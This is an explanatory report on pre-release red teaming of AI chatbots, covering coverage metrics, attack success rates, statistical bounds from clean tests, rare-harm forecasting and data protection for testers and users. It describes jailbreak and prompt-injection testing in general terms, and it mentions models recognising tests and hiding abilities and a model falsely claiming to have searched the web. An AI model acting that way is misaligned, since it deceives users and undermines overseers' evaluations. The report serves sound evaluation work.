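A bank's chatbot would need a different plan again. It could give bad advice about debt or leak a customer's account details. A customer might try to talk the chatbot out of its rules, or an outsider might hide instructions in a document it reads. The bank should test the chatbot in the languages its customers speak and test any tools it can use, particularly if it can move money. The bank should also consider customers who are confused, desperate or unused to computers, since they may be less likely to notice a mistake.

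The version tested also matters. Customers won't use a helpful-only model, and a nearly finished version may lack monitoring the company plans to add. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released system fully represents what users get, so no test before release can be fully representative. The interface matters too, because an API lets testers run thousands of automated attempts, while the ordinary product lets them see how people will actually use the system.

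Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that current evaluations concentrate on fixed benchmarks, judgments by outside annotators and red teaming, and measure too little of what a person can do with the model's help. They propose measuring uplift, meaning the help a model gives beyond what conventional tools already provide. A model might give an expert nothing new but help a beginner past the step where most beginners fail, and a test of the model alone could miss this difference.

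A company cannot test everything. With 14 categories of harm, 8 languages and 34 attack techniques, there are 3,808 combinations, or 15,232 if each is tested in four settings. The company therefore has to concentrate on the combinations where harm is likely or severe. It should also state which ones it left out, because readers may otherwise assume that the system is safe in a language the company doesn't mention.

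### How researchers measure coverage

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes one of two recent methods for measuring coverage numerically. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, combine 14 categories of unsafe content with the 8 languages that Meta's Llama model supports, which gives 112 combinations. An attacking model writes 10,000 prompts for each combination. A combination counts as covered if more than 1,000 of its prompts succeed and are sufficiently different from one another. Coverage is the share of combinations that are covered.

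This measure counts successful attacks, so a high figure can mean either a good red team or an unsafe model. It also leaves out some failures. If 900 prompts succeed in Polish and 1,100 in French, only the French cell counts, although both results should worry a developer. To decide on a release, a company needs to know how many cells it tested as well as how many produced harm.

Hu and colleagues add two other measures. Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per cell. Fidelity is how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. On a fixed budget, improving one measure often worsens another. For example, a red team can raise coverage by relying on a few topics that work well, or by using phrases no customer would type. Hu and colleagues would prioritize coverage when looking for new risks, diversity when producing examples for safety training,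 and fidelity when estimating how often a product will break its rules in ordinary use.

Fidelity also affects privacy. To measure fidelity, Hu and colleagues trained a small model on a dataset of real users' prompts, all in English. A developer that wants its tests to resemble its own customers' conversations has a reason to collect those conversations, but it would need to ask whether invented prompts or an existing dataset would do nearly as well.

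*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measures coverage of prompt injection attacks, using a classification with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A technique counts as covered if it produces at least one successful attack. The paper's automated red team covered more than 90% of the techniques against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, while none of the comparison methods exceeded 65%. Part of this advantage comes from using the same classification to guide the red team's attacks and to score them.

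Their broader argument is persuasive, though. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a system is only as secure as its weakest point. They cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker used only one kind of technique, the model withstood it in 36%, which means the general attacker had not fully explored a technique available to it.

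A search for vulnerabilities can also have a high success rate but narrow coverage. In another study that Damianakis and Psounis describe, a search that kept reusing successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that kept trying new approaches had a success rate of 40% but found 81. A developer that compared only the success rates would have chosen the search that found far fewer vulnerabilities.

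Both coverage measures depend on a list someone wrote. A red team can cover every item and still miss a harm that nobody thought to include. Damianakis and Psounis also test one sub-technique at a time, although real attacks often combine several. Open-ended testing by people with different experience therefore remains useful, though its coverage is hard to express as a percentage.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

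Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that many comparisons of this rate between models have little meaning, whether a company is comparing its new model with the previous one or with a competitor's.

Differences in how researchers count attempts can distort comparisons between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method produced 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising, while the other produced one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 independent tries is about 98%. Most of the gap between the two methods could therefore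 come from the number of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, without any special attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best specialised attack in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as questions about how to use adult dating apps and how paid adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at ten requests that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found only one whose answer would clearly do so, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. An attack that got a model to answer all ten would have a success rate of 100%, even though the model might have done almost nothing wrong.

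Judges make mistakes as well. A judge here is a person or, more often, a program that decides whether each response is harmful. Let α be the true rate of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both produce harmful responses half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports a harmful response rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. It catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones.

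Under the same formula, the judge's errors cause more trouble when harm is rare, as it should be shortly before release. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the reported rate will be about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flagged responses will be harmless. Somebody has to read the flagged responses before the company can draw any conclusion.

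Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. They had eight automated judges assess 2,080 responses from two Llama models. A researcher also labelled the half that came from one of the two attack methods. By her labels, 4.2% of the first model's responses and 5.0% of the second's were harmful, which is too small a difference to matter. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, flagged 4.4% and 1.9%, so the second model looked safer. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, so the first model looked safer.

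One reason was that the HarmBench classifier missed many of the second model's fake news stories and fake reviews. Another was that OpenAI's tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 labelled responses, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the researcher considered harmful.

Even with one judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as harmful. When a judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only a score of 5 gave 1.3%. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Their experiment was limited by its English prompts, older models and single human labeller, who could not check every claim about unfamiliar places. But the results show how easily a company could choose the judge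 that makes its model look best, even by accident.

Before testing, a company should write down what counts as a harmful result, how many tries each request gets and who will judge the responses. It should also check the judge against human labels for each system it compares. Without these steps, a fall in the rate of harmful results from 5% to 2% between two versions of a model might reflect a change in the test.

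Individual findings are still just as useful. If a tester gets a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, the bank has a problem to fix, whatever the attack's success rate.

### What developers disclose about their testing

Readers can't judge a report of no problems without knowing how hard the testers looked for them. Ahmad and colleagues list what a developer might disclose: which versions people tested and when, which areas the tests covered, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. Their list omits the number of hours and attempts, which readers need to tell a brief look from a serious attack.

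The Code requires companies to report more, but to the AI Office rather than to the public. They must describe the access and other resources they gave internal and external evaluators, explain how they scored the results, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and evaluators should have experience such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field.

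A team of five working for twenty days has 100 person-days, less than one for each of the 112 cells in Hu and colleagues' grid. Automated attacks can fill in many of the cells, but evaluators still need time to design the tests and read the results. Outside evaluators often have limited access and little time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' outside testing with the Code's standards. It covers models from that year, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. More recent system cards, such as Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's for Astra, describe testing at higher risk tiers. These cards help readers see what the companies tested, but to judge how thorough the testing was, readers would also need to know how many testers there were, how long they worked and what access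 each group had.

The number of attempts, such as the 150 against Gemini 3.8 Flash, is a useful measure of effort in automated tests, but some attempts take more computing than others. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that one attempt by their system took 0.6 seconds of a graphics processor's time, including training, against 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other systems. They therefore compare the systems using the same amount of computing for each, which is fairer than giving each the same number of attempts.

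A developer can disclose most of this without exposing anybody's personal data. For example, it can say that twelve testers spent 600 hours testing a model in five languages, and that four of them had worked in biosecurity, without publishing their names. Under the Code, the developer also may not store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

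## How many tests a safety claim needs

If a developer reports 300 attacks and no harmful results, that is some evidence that its system is safe, but weaker evidence than many readers would assume. Its strength is easy to calculate if every test has the same chance of producing harm and no test affects another. Real tests often break both assumptions, and the developer then usually needs to run more tests.

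### What a clean result rules out

Let p be the harm rate, the probability that one test attempt produces a harmful result under a stated scoring rule. The chance that a single test produces no harm is 1 − p. For n independent tests, these chances multiply:

chance of a clean result = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a bank's chatbot reveals another customer's details in 1% of attacks. If the bank runs 50 attacks, it has a 61% chance of seeing no leak. If it runs 299, the chance falls just below 5%.

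A clean result from a system whose true harm rate is unacceptable is a false certification. To keep the chance of one below a chosen limit, a company needs at least this many tests, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n = ln(limit) / ln(1 − p)

With a limit of 5%, the company needs 299 tests to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which covers AI in safety-critical engineering, gives the same figures.

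The formula also gives the harm rate p at which a system would pass all n tests only 5% of the time. That rate is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, a company can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a harm rate of 1% or more would have passed all 300 tests at most 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

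One harmful result in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the company then fixes the flaw, it has a slightly different system, and repeating the same 300 prompts proves little because the fix may work only for those prompts. Scoring mistakes also weaken the bound. If an automated judge catches only half of the harmful responses, 300 clean tests rule out only rates above about 2%, rather than 1%.

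### From the cost of a mistake to a number of tests

The 5% limit is a convention that doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) instead derives the number of tests from the ratio between the loss from an unsafe release and the loss from an unnecessary delay.

The method compares two possibilities. Either the system has an unacceptable harm rate p, or it has an acceptable rate, which Kaur usually sets at half of p because safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. The likelihood ratio shows how much more or less probable a clean result is if the system is unsafe:

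likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result is equally likely either way, so it isn't evidence for either. A ratio close to zero is strong evidence of safety. If 520 tests are clean and the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A company that had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the unsafe rate, 0.1%, at about 44%, which gives it little reason to release the system.

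The company's prior odds are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, as judged before the tests. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the tests. If an unsafe release would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, the company should release only when these final odds are 1 to 100 or lower. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no higher than:

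threshold = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

Solving for the number of tests gives, for small p and a comparison rate half as high:

n ≈ 2 × ln(loss ratio × prior odds) / p

The table shows the exact results for even prior odds. The first two rows are Kaur's figures, and the third applies the same formula.

| Loss ratio | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
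| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |

The number of tests needed grows with the logarithm of the loss ratio and in inverse proportion to the harm rate. Raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of tests, while lowering the harm rate 100-fold multiplies it by about 100. A company and its regulator may disagree about whether a disaster would be 100 or 1,000 times worse than a delay, but the higher ratio requires only 50% more tests. They should spend more time deciding which harm rate the tests have to rule out.

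A company can manipulate the other two inputs, the prior odds and the comparison rate. If it claims to be 90% sure before testing that its system is acceptable, it needs 478 tests at a 1% harm rate instead of 915. If it puts the prior odds that the system is unacceptable at 1 to 100, the formula requires no tests. A sensible default is 50-50 odds, unless the company can show outsiders why it's more confident. The number of tests also depends on the comparison rate. If an acceptable system would cause almost no harm, 459 tests are enough, but telling a 1% harm rate from 0.9% takes more than 4,500.

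The formula also affects how a company should interpret a single harmful result. In 520 tests comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, testers would expect about five harmful results from the worse system and about three from the better one, so finding only one suggests the better system. For rarer harms, one harmful result suggests the worse system instead. Kaur calculates that below a harm rate of about 0.13%, one harmful result in 520 tests is stronger evidence than a clean result. A reproducible harmful result also proves that the system can cause the harm, a possibility that no number of clean tests can rule out.

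Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the underlying bound dates from 1983. Readers can check the formulas themselves, so the lack of peer review matters less than it would for an experiment. A bigger limitation is that Kaur assumes the harm rates. The table shows what a company would need if its system had a given harm rate, but nobody knows the true rate for most serious harms.

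### Where the tolerable harm rate comes from

A company also has to decide which harm rate is unacceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that neither the EU AI Act nor the main American risk framework sets an acceptable probability of failure. They propose that a public authority set one, as aviation authorities do. For example, a critical aircraft function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion operating hours.

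Testing alone would not be a practical way to show that an AI system meets aviation's failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule of three to a failure rate of one in a billion runs and finds that a program would need about three billion runs without a failure. Levy and Perl don't claim that their statistical tools, which measure failures under random disturbances, cover deliberate attacks.

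A company can instead work out a tolerable rate for its own product:

tolerable harm rate = tolerable number of harms / expected adversarial attempts

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected number of harms by multiplying the number of queries by the harm rate.

Suppose a bank expects 2,000 attempts a year to extract other customers' details and decides it could detect and repair two small leaks. Its tolerable rate is then 0.1%, so it needs 2,995 clean tests under the 5% rule, or 9,204 with a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds. Suppose instead that a developer expects ten million attempts a year to get help with a weapon and would tolerate one success in ten years. Its tolerable rate is one in 100 million, so it would need 300 million clean tests under the rule of three.

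The severity of a harm therefore affects the number of tests mainly by lowering the number of harms a company can tolerate. Severity also raises the loss ratio, but this changes the number of tests only slightly.

The number of attempts is usually a guess, especially for a new product. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a deliberately high estimate of how many answered queries a day would help a novice attacker. A company should also choose a high estimate, because one that is ten times too low makes the tolerable rate ten times too high.

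A company can also reduce the number of attempts. If the developer in the example released its model only to vetted organisations, and this cut the expected attempts from 10 million to 10,000, it would need 300,000 clean tests instead of 300 million. Closing the accounts of people who keep attacking the model would also reduce attempts. The number of tests needed would fall by less if the remaining attackers were more skilled, since each of their attempts would be more likely to work.

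A safety claim has to account for repeated attempts at the same request. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they took 10,000 randomised answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

### Similar prompts count for less

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If a model refuses "How do I pick a lock?", it will probably also refuse "How can I pick a lock?", so the second prompt adds little evidence. A standard correction reduces the number of tests to an effective number:

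effective number of tests = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for identical results. With 520 prompts in groups of ten and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective number is 274, which raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With groups of 25, the effective number falls to about 153. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a statistical model that includes the grouping directly, but both methods show that similar prompts make false certification more likely.

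When a developer asks the same prompt several times, the rate of harmful results per prompt can differ from the rate per response. In a 2023 document on its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates that this is consistent with a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response is more relevant to a release because users receive responses. Developers could avoid this confusion by reporting both how many prompts produced harmful results and how many responses were harmful.

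### When a whole campaign is one test

A skilled red teamer tries something, sees how the model responds and adjusts the next attempt. Because each attempt depends on the previous ones, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. For a second trial, the company has to start again with a different tester, or a different random starting point for an automated attacker, and share nothing from the first. Twelve red teamers who exchange notes all week may therefore have completed only one trial between them.

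Campaigns can still provide strong evidence. Suppose a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 fixed prompts would provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. Three failed campaigns would be enough for a loss ratio of 100 with even prior odds.

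A campaign that succeeds against almost every model is much less useful. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, and five failures are weaker evidence than two from the better campaign. To judge how much evidence a red team's failures provide, we therefore need its success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

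To measure that success rate, a company needs a positive control, meaning a reference model it knows can cause the harm. It might use a helpful-only version or plant a flaw in a copy of the model. If the red team can't find the problem there, its failure to find one in the real model is very weak evidence of safety. Kaur found that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

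*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows how misleading a single run can be. Erdem had four AI models attack a server with three deliberately weak services, running each model 100 times under the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs. Earlier studies typically ran each model one to ten times.

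Erdem's server works like a positive control, since every failed run missed weaknesses that were there. A tester using the Qwen model would need 11 independent runs to have less than a 5% chance that none of them achieves a full break-in. With Gemini, two runs would be enough. These are older models, and Erdem's software pushed them to continue when they got stuck, so the rates won't carry over to other attackers, and a company would have to measure its own rates.

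Positive controls have two weaknesses. A few campaigns against the reference model give only a rough success rate. Nine successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true rate as low as about 61%. The real model may also recognise the test and hide its ability when the reference model didn't, in which case the company would overestimate what its red team can detect. Measuring how often a campaign succeeds against an acceptable model is harder still, because the company would first need a model it knows is acceptable.

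### What eight public test suites can show

Kaur applied the formulas to eight widely used test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none has enough for a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT 73% of the time and all 520 in AdvBench 59% of the time.

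Comparing two models' harm rates takes more tests than setting an upper bound on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The eight suites' chances of detecting that fall range from 15% to 59%. A company that reports no significant difference between its new model and the old one may have used too few prompts.

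These figures measure the suites' size, not their quality, and the eight suites don't all test the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Even a perfect score on either would be weak evidence of how the model responds to a determined attacker.

For the rarest harms, writing more prompts eventually stops helping. Kaur takes 100,000 independent tests as a practical maximum. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean tests can't halve the odds that a system is unsafe rather than acceptable. Kaur recommends that developers openly acknowledge this limit and rely on other kinds of evidence. The maximum is debatable because automated testing keeps getting cheaper, but running ten times as many tests only lowers the detectable rate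 tenfold.

### Test prompts and real traffic

All these calculations describe the prompts that a company tested. If real users ask different things, the true harm rate could be higher or lower than the bound. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But most of those requests were ordinary, so the test prompts may still be close to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

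OpenAI has tried to close the gap by testing new models on old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. Software removed identifying details. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies and compared the result with what happened after release.

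The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became noticeably more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast for that model was 21 times too low. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator and claim to have searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

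Another advantage of real conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests but labelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to their release. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those made from OpenAI's recent private data. An outside evaluator can therefore get a useful estimate without access to private conversations, at least for ordinary chat.

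Tests will still usually miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%.

### Estimating harms too rare to observe

If a company can't run enough tests to observe a rare harm, it may be able to extrapolate from how close the model came to causing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), most of whose authors work at Anthropic, develops one way to do this. A prompt that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts, and that probability is more informative than the single safe answer.

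Their method estimates the probability q that each test prompt produces a harmful answer and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln q). The highest scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

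That is impressive for a sample one hundredth of the size, but a factor of ten is a large error for a release decision. The method also assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computing.

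Angell and colleagues address this last problem with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its answers and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. With this method, they could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Under the rule of three, they would need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful, to rule out the same rate.

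Kaur says that an adaptive testing method would extend what tests can certify if the number of tests it needed grew more slowly than 1/p. Importance sampling looks like a partial answer because it estimates the harm rate for a given prompt with far fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the result may apply only to that exact prompt. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording the request raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so the developer would still need to test many wordings.

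Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens when attackers repeat their attempts. They estimate how much the chance of success varies between harmful requests, and summarise the share of very resistant requests in a number α. If a share S of requests has succeeded within n attempts each, the forecast for a larger number N is:

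share that succeeds within N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. In the experiments, forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, had an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The ranking of attacks can also change with repetition. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

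A newer method needs no access to the model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with a random set of prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, search for similar ones and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they tested it on overlong and repetitive answers, not dangerous ones. They also assembled the prompts automatically from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities help compare models but don't predict how often real users would see the behaviour.

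Forecasts of harm rates give a company better grounds for delaying a release than for approving one. If a forecast puts the harm rate above the tolerable rate, the company has a good reason to delay and investigate, even if it has seen no harm yet. A forecast just below the tolerable rate is much less useful when forecasts are often off by a factor of ten. With a tolerable rate of one in 100,000, a company would want a forecast below one in a million, and it would still have to consider whether attackers will use prompts unlike the ones it tested.

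## Deciding which personal data a release needs

Realistic tests sometimes require other people's data. OpenAI forecast a new model's behaviour more accurately from its own users' conversations than from a public collection, so other developers have a reason to want private conversations too. EU law allows companies to use such data within limits, but they need a reason for each item, and a general need for realistic tests is too vague to justify copying a whole customer database.

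### A procedure for each item of data

A company can begin by naming the decision that the data could change. For example, a bank might want to record the ages of the people who test its chatbot. Those ages could change a decision if the bank would recruit older testers after finding that it had none. The bank shouldn't ask for ages if it would keep the same team regardless.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy authorities, takes a similar approach to AI models. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a company can rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without consent. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined, and real rather than speculative. A company that kept every chat in case it became useful would struggle to meet this standard.

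The company then looks for a less intrusive source. The EDPB asks whether the alternative would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But its opinion also cites a 2008 view from Miguel Poiares Maduro, then an adviser to the EU's highest court, that an alternative only has to perform adequately. If invented conversations reveal 80% of the failures that real ones do, the company could use real ones under the first standard but perhaps not under the second. The company can avoid much of this disagreement by deciding beforehand how accurate the test must be for this release. Any source that reaches that accuracy is then good enough, even if real conversations would be more accurate.

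If the company can't avoid using personal data, it limits which fields it collects, how many people it includes, who has access and how long it keeps the data. The bank could ask for an age band instead of a date of birth, and it could sample its customers instead of using them all. It might give access only to the two analysts who need the file, rather than the whole engineering department. Before it collects anything, the bank should also set a deletion date, such as 30 days after the release decision, and name someone to delete the file. Otherwise the file will probably be kept because nobody has a reason to delete it.

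### From no personal data to identified people

Many tests need no personal data. To find out whether its chatbot reveals other customers' balances, a bank can fill a copy of its database with fictional customers. The test loses little, because a chatbot that leaks an invented balance would probably leak a real one. Invented questions are less reliable, because the staff who write them may not think of what a confused or angry customer would type.

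Synthetic data narrows that gap. A program learns patterns from real records and generates artificial ones, such as thousands of complaints with realistic lengths and spelling mistakes. Tests that use this data still miss unusual cases that the program smoothed away or never learned. Synthetic data can also contain real details. The EDPB warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a trained model, and a model that generates test data could repeat it.

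Aggregated data consists of totals and averages, such as the fact that 12% of customers write in Polish. The bank can use these figures to decide how many tests to run in each language, but they don't include individual messages to replay. Small totals can identify people. If only one customer in a village complained about a mortgage, a table of complaints by village describes that customer.

Pseudonymised data keeps individual records but replaces names with codes. Testers can still replay a whole conversation or see how several conversations with the same customer are related, but they cannot easily contact the customer or check an answer against the real account unless somebody uses the key that links codes to names.

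Whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data depends on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give the example of a hospital that sends patient records without names to an independent research institute. The records may be anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. But when a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, the records are personal data for both, because the shop can identify its customers. An outside evaluator who follows a developer's instructions is in the agency's position. The guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

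A company needs identified data when it has to pay somebody, verify a qualification or compare an answer with a real account. Identified data gives testers the most detail, but people may be less frank if they know the company can identify them.

This order is only a rough guide. A long conversation with no name attached, in which a nurse describes her divorce and her employer, reveals more than the names of people who attended a training day. According to the EDPB, the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique. A company should therefore consider what the records reveal as well as what kind of data they are.

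### What to record about red teamers

A red team's expertise affects how much its results are worth, so a developer has good reason to check it. If the plan requires a biologist, the developer can look at the candidate's degree certificate and record the field, the level and the date of the check. It doesn't need to keep a copy of the certificate, which may also show a date of birth.

Collecting each tester's background is harder to justify. A developer that wants a mix of ages, regions and professions only needs to know the makeup of the whole team, which it can learn from a voluntary survey without names. Even then, the answers may identify individual testers. Suppose 20 testers each choose from ten professions, five regions, three age bands and two genders. There are 300 possible combinations, and if all are equally common, any one tester has a 94% chance of being the only person with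 theirs. If the survey asks only about profession, that chance falls to about 14%.

The developer can reduce this problem by storing a separate total for each question instead of one row per person. It would then know that six testers were over 50 and four came from Africa, but not whether any tester was both. If the developer wants to test how older African users fare, these totals won't be enough, and it may have to ask a narrower question. Storing testers' opinions of the project separately from their demographic details also helps. The EDPB gives survey answers without demographic details as an example of data that is probably hard to link to anybody.

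To pay testers, a company needs their names, bank details and tax records. The payroll department needs this data, but the people who analyse the attacks can use tester codes instead. Tax law may require the company to keep payment records for years, but that doesn't justify keeping the link between a tester's name and every hateful or violent prompt the tester wrote. If that link leaked without an explanation of why the prompts were written, it could embarrass or endanger the tester.

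Wellbeing data needs the most care because it can include health information, such as a note that a tester has nightmares or sees a therapist. A developer can protect testers while collecting little of it, by limiting the hours anyone spends on disturbing material, letting testers refuse a topic without giving a reason, and paying for an outside counsellor who reports only the number of sessions. In a team of four, even that number could reveal who went, so the counsellor should combine figures from several teams or report once a year. A manager needs to know that a tester requires sick leave or a change of duties, but usually not the diagnosis.

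### Replaying users' conversations

Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from four ChatGPT releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and anyone using Temporary Chats. They also excluded traffic from the API and the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files. The results are therefore most reliable for ordinary chat among the remaining users.

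The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved after release, although the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the release. The replay forecasts beat those from OpenAI's difficult prompts in six of nine categories of forbidden content, and the overall advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They beat a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but not overall.

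Replay was most useful when behaviour changed. It beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so the method is valuable mainly as a warning. It would have revealed the false claims about web searches before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which they first appeared.

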